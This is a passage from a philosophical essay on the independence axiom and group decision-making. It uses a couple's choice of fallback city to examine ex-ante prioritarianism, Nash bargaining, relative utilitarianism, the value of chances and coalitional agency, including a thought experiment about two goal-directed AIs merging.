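But the event isn't enough to explain what the couple does. If the chance of an offer had been 5% instead of 80%, Boston would have been the better fallback, by 0.248 to 0.233. In both cases the couple needs the fallback only if no offer comes, so the events are the same. The utility function would therefore have to depend on how likely the offer had been. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that if outcomes can include anything that affects a choice, nobody can violate independence, and the axiom no longer gives any guidance. Thornley's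 appeal to disappointment avoids this problem because disappointment is something a person feels. The couple's wish to be fair might qualify too, but then nobody can use the axiom to call them irrational.

### When everyone expects less

A more serious objection comes from a debate in ethics. Prioritarians hold that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Ex-ante prioritarians apply this to each person's expected well-being, before anyone knows how things will turn out. They put it through a function that rises more slowly as well-being increases, and add up the results. If the function is the logarithm, the sum gives the same ranking as multiplying the expectations, so the couple's rule is a form of ex-ante prioritarianism.

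Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves that every view of this form can recommend a series of choices that lowers everyone's expectations. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two changes Alice and Bob can make. After heads, the change would give Alice 1.6 and Bob 0.6. After tails, it would give Alice 0.6 and Bob 1.6. If they refuse the change, each has 1.

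Once the coin has landed, accepting gives a product of 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 and refusing gives a product of 1, so they refuse. They refuse whichever way the coin lands, so each expects 1. Each would have expected 1.1 if they had always accepted, which means a rule meant to be fair to both has made both worse off in expectation.

An updateless couple avoids this. The policy of accepting has a product of 1.21 when judged before the toss, so they adopt it and keep to it. Gustafsson considers a similar view, called resolute ex-ante prioritarianism, and raises two objections.

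The first problem is that someone has to choose which past moment counts as "before". Suppose that a month before Bob applied for the job in California, there was a 75% chance that Alice's employer would send the couple to Atlanta for good, but it didn't. Atlanta is still the better fallback judged from last week, but judged from last month, when Alice had excellent prospects too, Boston is better, by 0.323 to 0.317. Gustafsson considers starting from each person's first choice, but if Alice makes the decision after heads and Bob makes it after tails, they may start from different moments and both refuse again. Starting from the beginning of time gives everyone the same moment, but it is doubtful that people who might never have existed had any expected well-being then.

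The second objection is that the couple ends up favouring the person who is better off. After heads, they raise Alice from 1 to 1.6 and let Bob fall to 0.6, even though they already know who will gain. People who multiply utilities to protect whoever is worse off can't easily accept this. Alice and Bob could answer that they only wanted to share their prospects fairly, and that Bob had the same chance as Alice. This is consistent, but then they can't also defend multiplying utilities as a way of protecting the person who does badly.

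### Is the Nash solution irrational?

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, makes the same charge against Nash bargaining itself. An arbitrator has to give an item that can't be divided to one of two people. The Nash solution is to toss a coin. If u is the arbitrator's utility function, and a₁ and a₂ are the two ways of giving the item away, the coin toss is worth

½u(a₁) + ½u(a₂)

The expected utility of the toss can't be more than both u(a₁) and u(a₂), so an arbitrator who follows the axioms can't strictly prefer the toss to both options. Peitler concludes that the Nash solution isn't rational, and proposes a requirement of "no benefit of randomization". This means that an option that is among the best when lotteries aren't available must still be among the best when they are.

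Together with some standard axioms, this leads Peitler to relative utilitarianism. The arbitrator rescales each person's utility so that disagreement counts as 0 and the best available option counts as 1, then chooses the option with the highest sum. With zero as the disagreement point, Atlanta scores 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 for the couple and Boston scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the couple moves to Boston rather than drawing lots.

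However, the couple still changes its mind about the fallback. When they choose between the two plans that include California, the best available expected utility is 0.52 for Alice and 0.92 for Bob. After rescaling, the plan with Atlanta scores 1.91 and the plan with Boston scores 1.77. So relative utilitarians also prefer Boston to Atlanta and yet choose Atlanta as the fallback. Peitler allows this because he requires a group to follow the axioms within each bargaining problem, but not to keep the same preferences across problems. If the offer doesn't come and the couple starts bargaining again, they will want to pay the bookmaker's penny. Peitler's solution removes the preference for mixtures but not the inconsistency that made independence seem important.

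Peitler also tries to explain why tossing a coin seems so fair. People may enjoy a public toss, or at least find it easier to lose one than to be passed over. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. A rational arbitrator can accept all these reasons. To set them aside, Peitler asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and he doubts that we would still give up the axioms for the sake of such a toss. He adds that the American Arbitration Association, which wants its arbitrators to be fair, reports that they decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence, because one side in a legal dispute usually has the better case, while neither person has a better claim to Peitler's item.

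### The value of having had a chance

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, think that a chance can be worth having in itself. They discuss a case that Peter Diamond used against Harsanyi in 1967, in which somebody must give a good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie or toss a coin. They suggest that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. If a 50% chance is worth 0.6 of the good, the toss is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the good to either person is worth 1. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the toss is public, so Peitler's secret coin is still fairer than no coin.

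Chances also give a reason to stick to the plan. A common puzzle for people who favour coin tosses is why they shouldn't toss again after the coin lands for Bobbie, if a toss was the fairest choice before. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that if tails meant Robbie would get the good and heads led to a second toss, Robbie's overall chance would be three quarters and Bobbie's one quarter, and tossing again would take back something the first toss had given Bobbie.

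The same reasoning applies to Alice. Under the plan, she had a 20% chance of living in Atlanta. If the couple would always have switched to Boston when the offer fell through, she never had that chance. A couple who care about having given her that chance therefore now have a reason to go to Atlanta. They can go without acting against their preferences or pretending that the offer is still possible.

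This is a better answer to Thornley's objection than an appeal to resolve alone, but it doesn't go as far as Garrabrant wants, because it works only if the couple actually made the plan. The couple who lost the California job overnight, without having discussed a fallback, had given Alice no chance of Atlanta, so moving to Boston would take nothing away from her. Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend resolute choice in every case either. They consider someone who dislikes betting on an urn with unknown numbers of each colour. After learning more about which balls are in play, this person may reasonably prefer a different bet, because nobody loses a benefit they had already received.

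### Agents made of several parts

Another defence starts from how agents form. In an approach called coalitional agency, some researchers think of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals, and ask what kind of agent those smaller agents would agree to form.

Dai described two AIs, one that wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and one that wants the same for staples. They can't both succeed, and a war might leave both with nothing. Suppose they merged into a single AI that maximised the sum of their utilities, and making staples had a slightly better chance of success. The merged AI would make only staples, so the paperclip AI wouldn't agree to the merger. Both might agree to let a fair coin decide which to make, but an AI that strictly preferred the coin flip to making only staples would violate the independence axiom.

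The two AIs could avoid this by tossing a coin that they both trust, then building an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. The new AI would satisfy every axiom, and so would the original AIs, since each just wants the best chance of reaching its own goal. On this account, none of the AIs has to prefer a mixture to its parts, and the original two use the lottery only to reach an agreement.

Defenders of coalitional agency reply that real partners can rarely settle everything with one coin toss. The loser has a strong incentive to back out, the partners may lie about how much they want things, and they can't foresee all the decisions they will face. They may do better with a procedure that gives each of them some lasting control, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Such a procedure can lead to choices that no single utility function would produce.

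This gives people who don't fully trust each other a good reason to accept some inconsistency. It also makes the violation look more like a drawback of living with others than an ideal of rationality. If Alice and Bob trusted each other completely, they could draw lots once, with a 42% chance of Atlanta, and move to whichever city came up.
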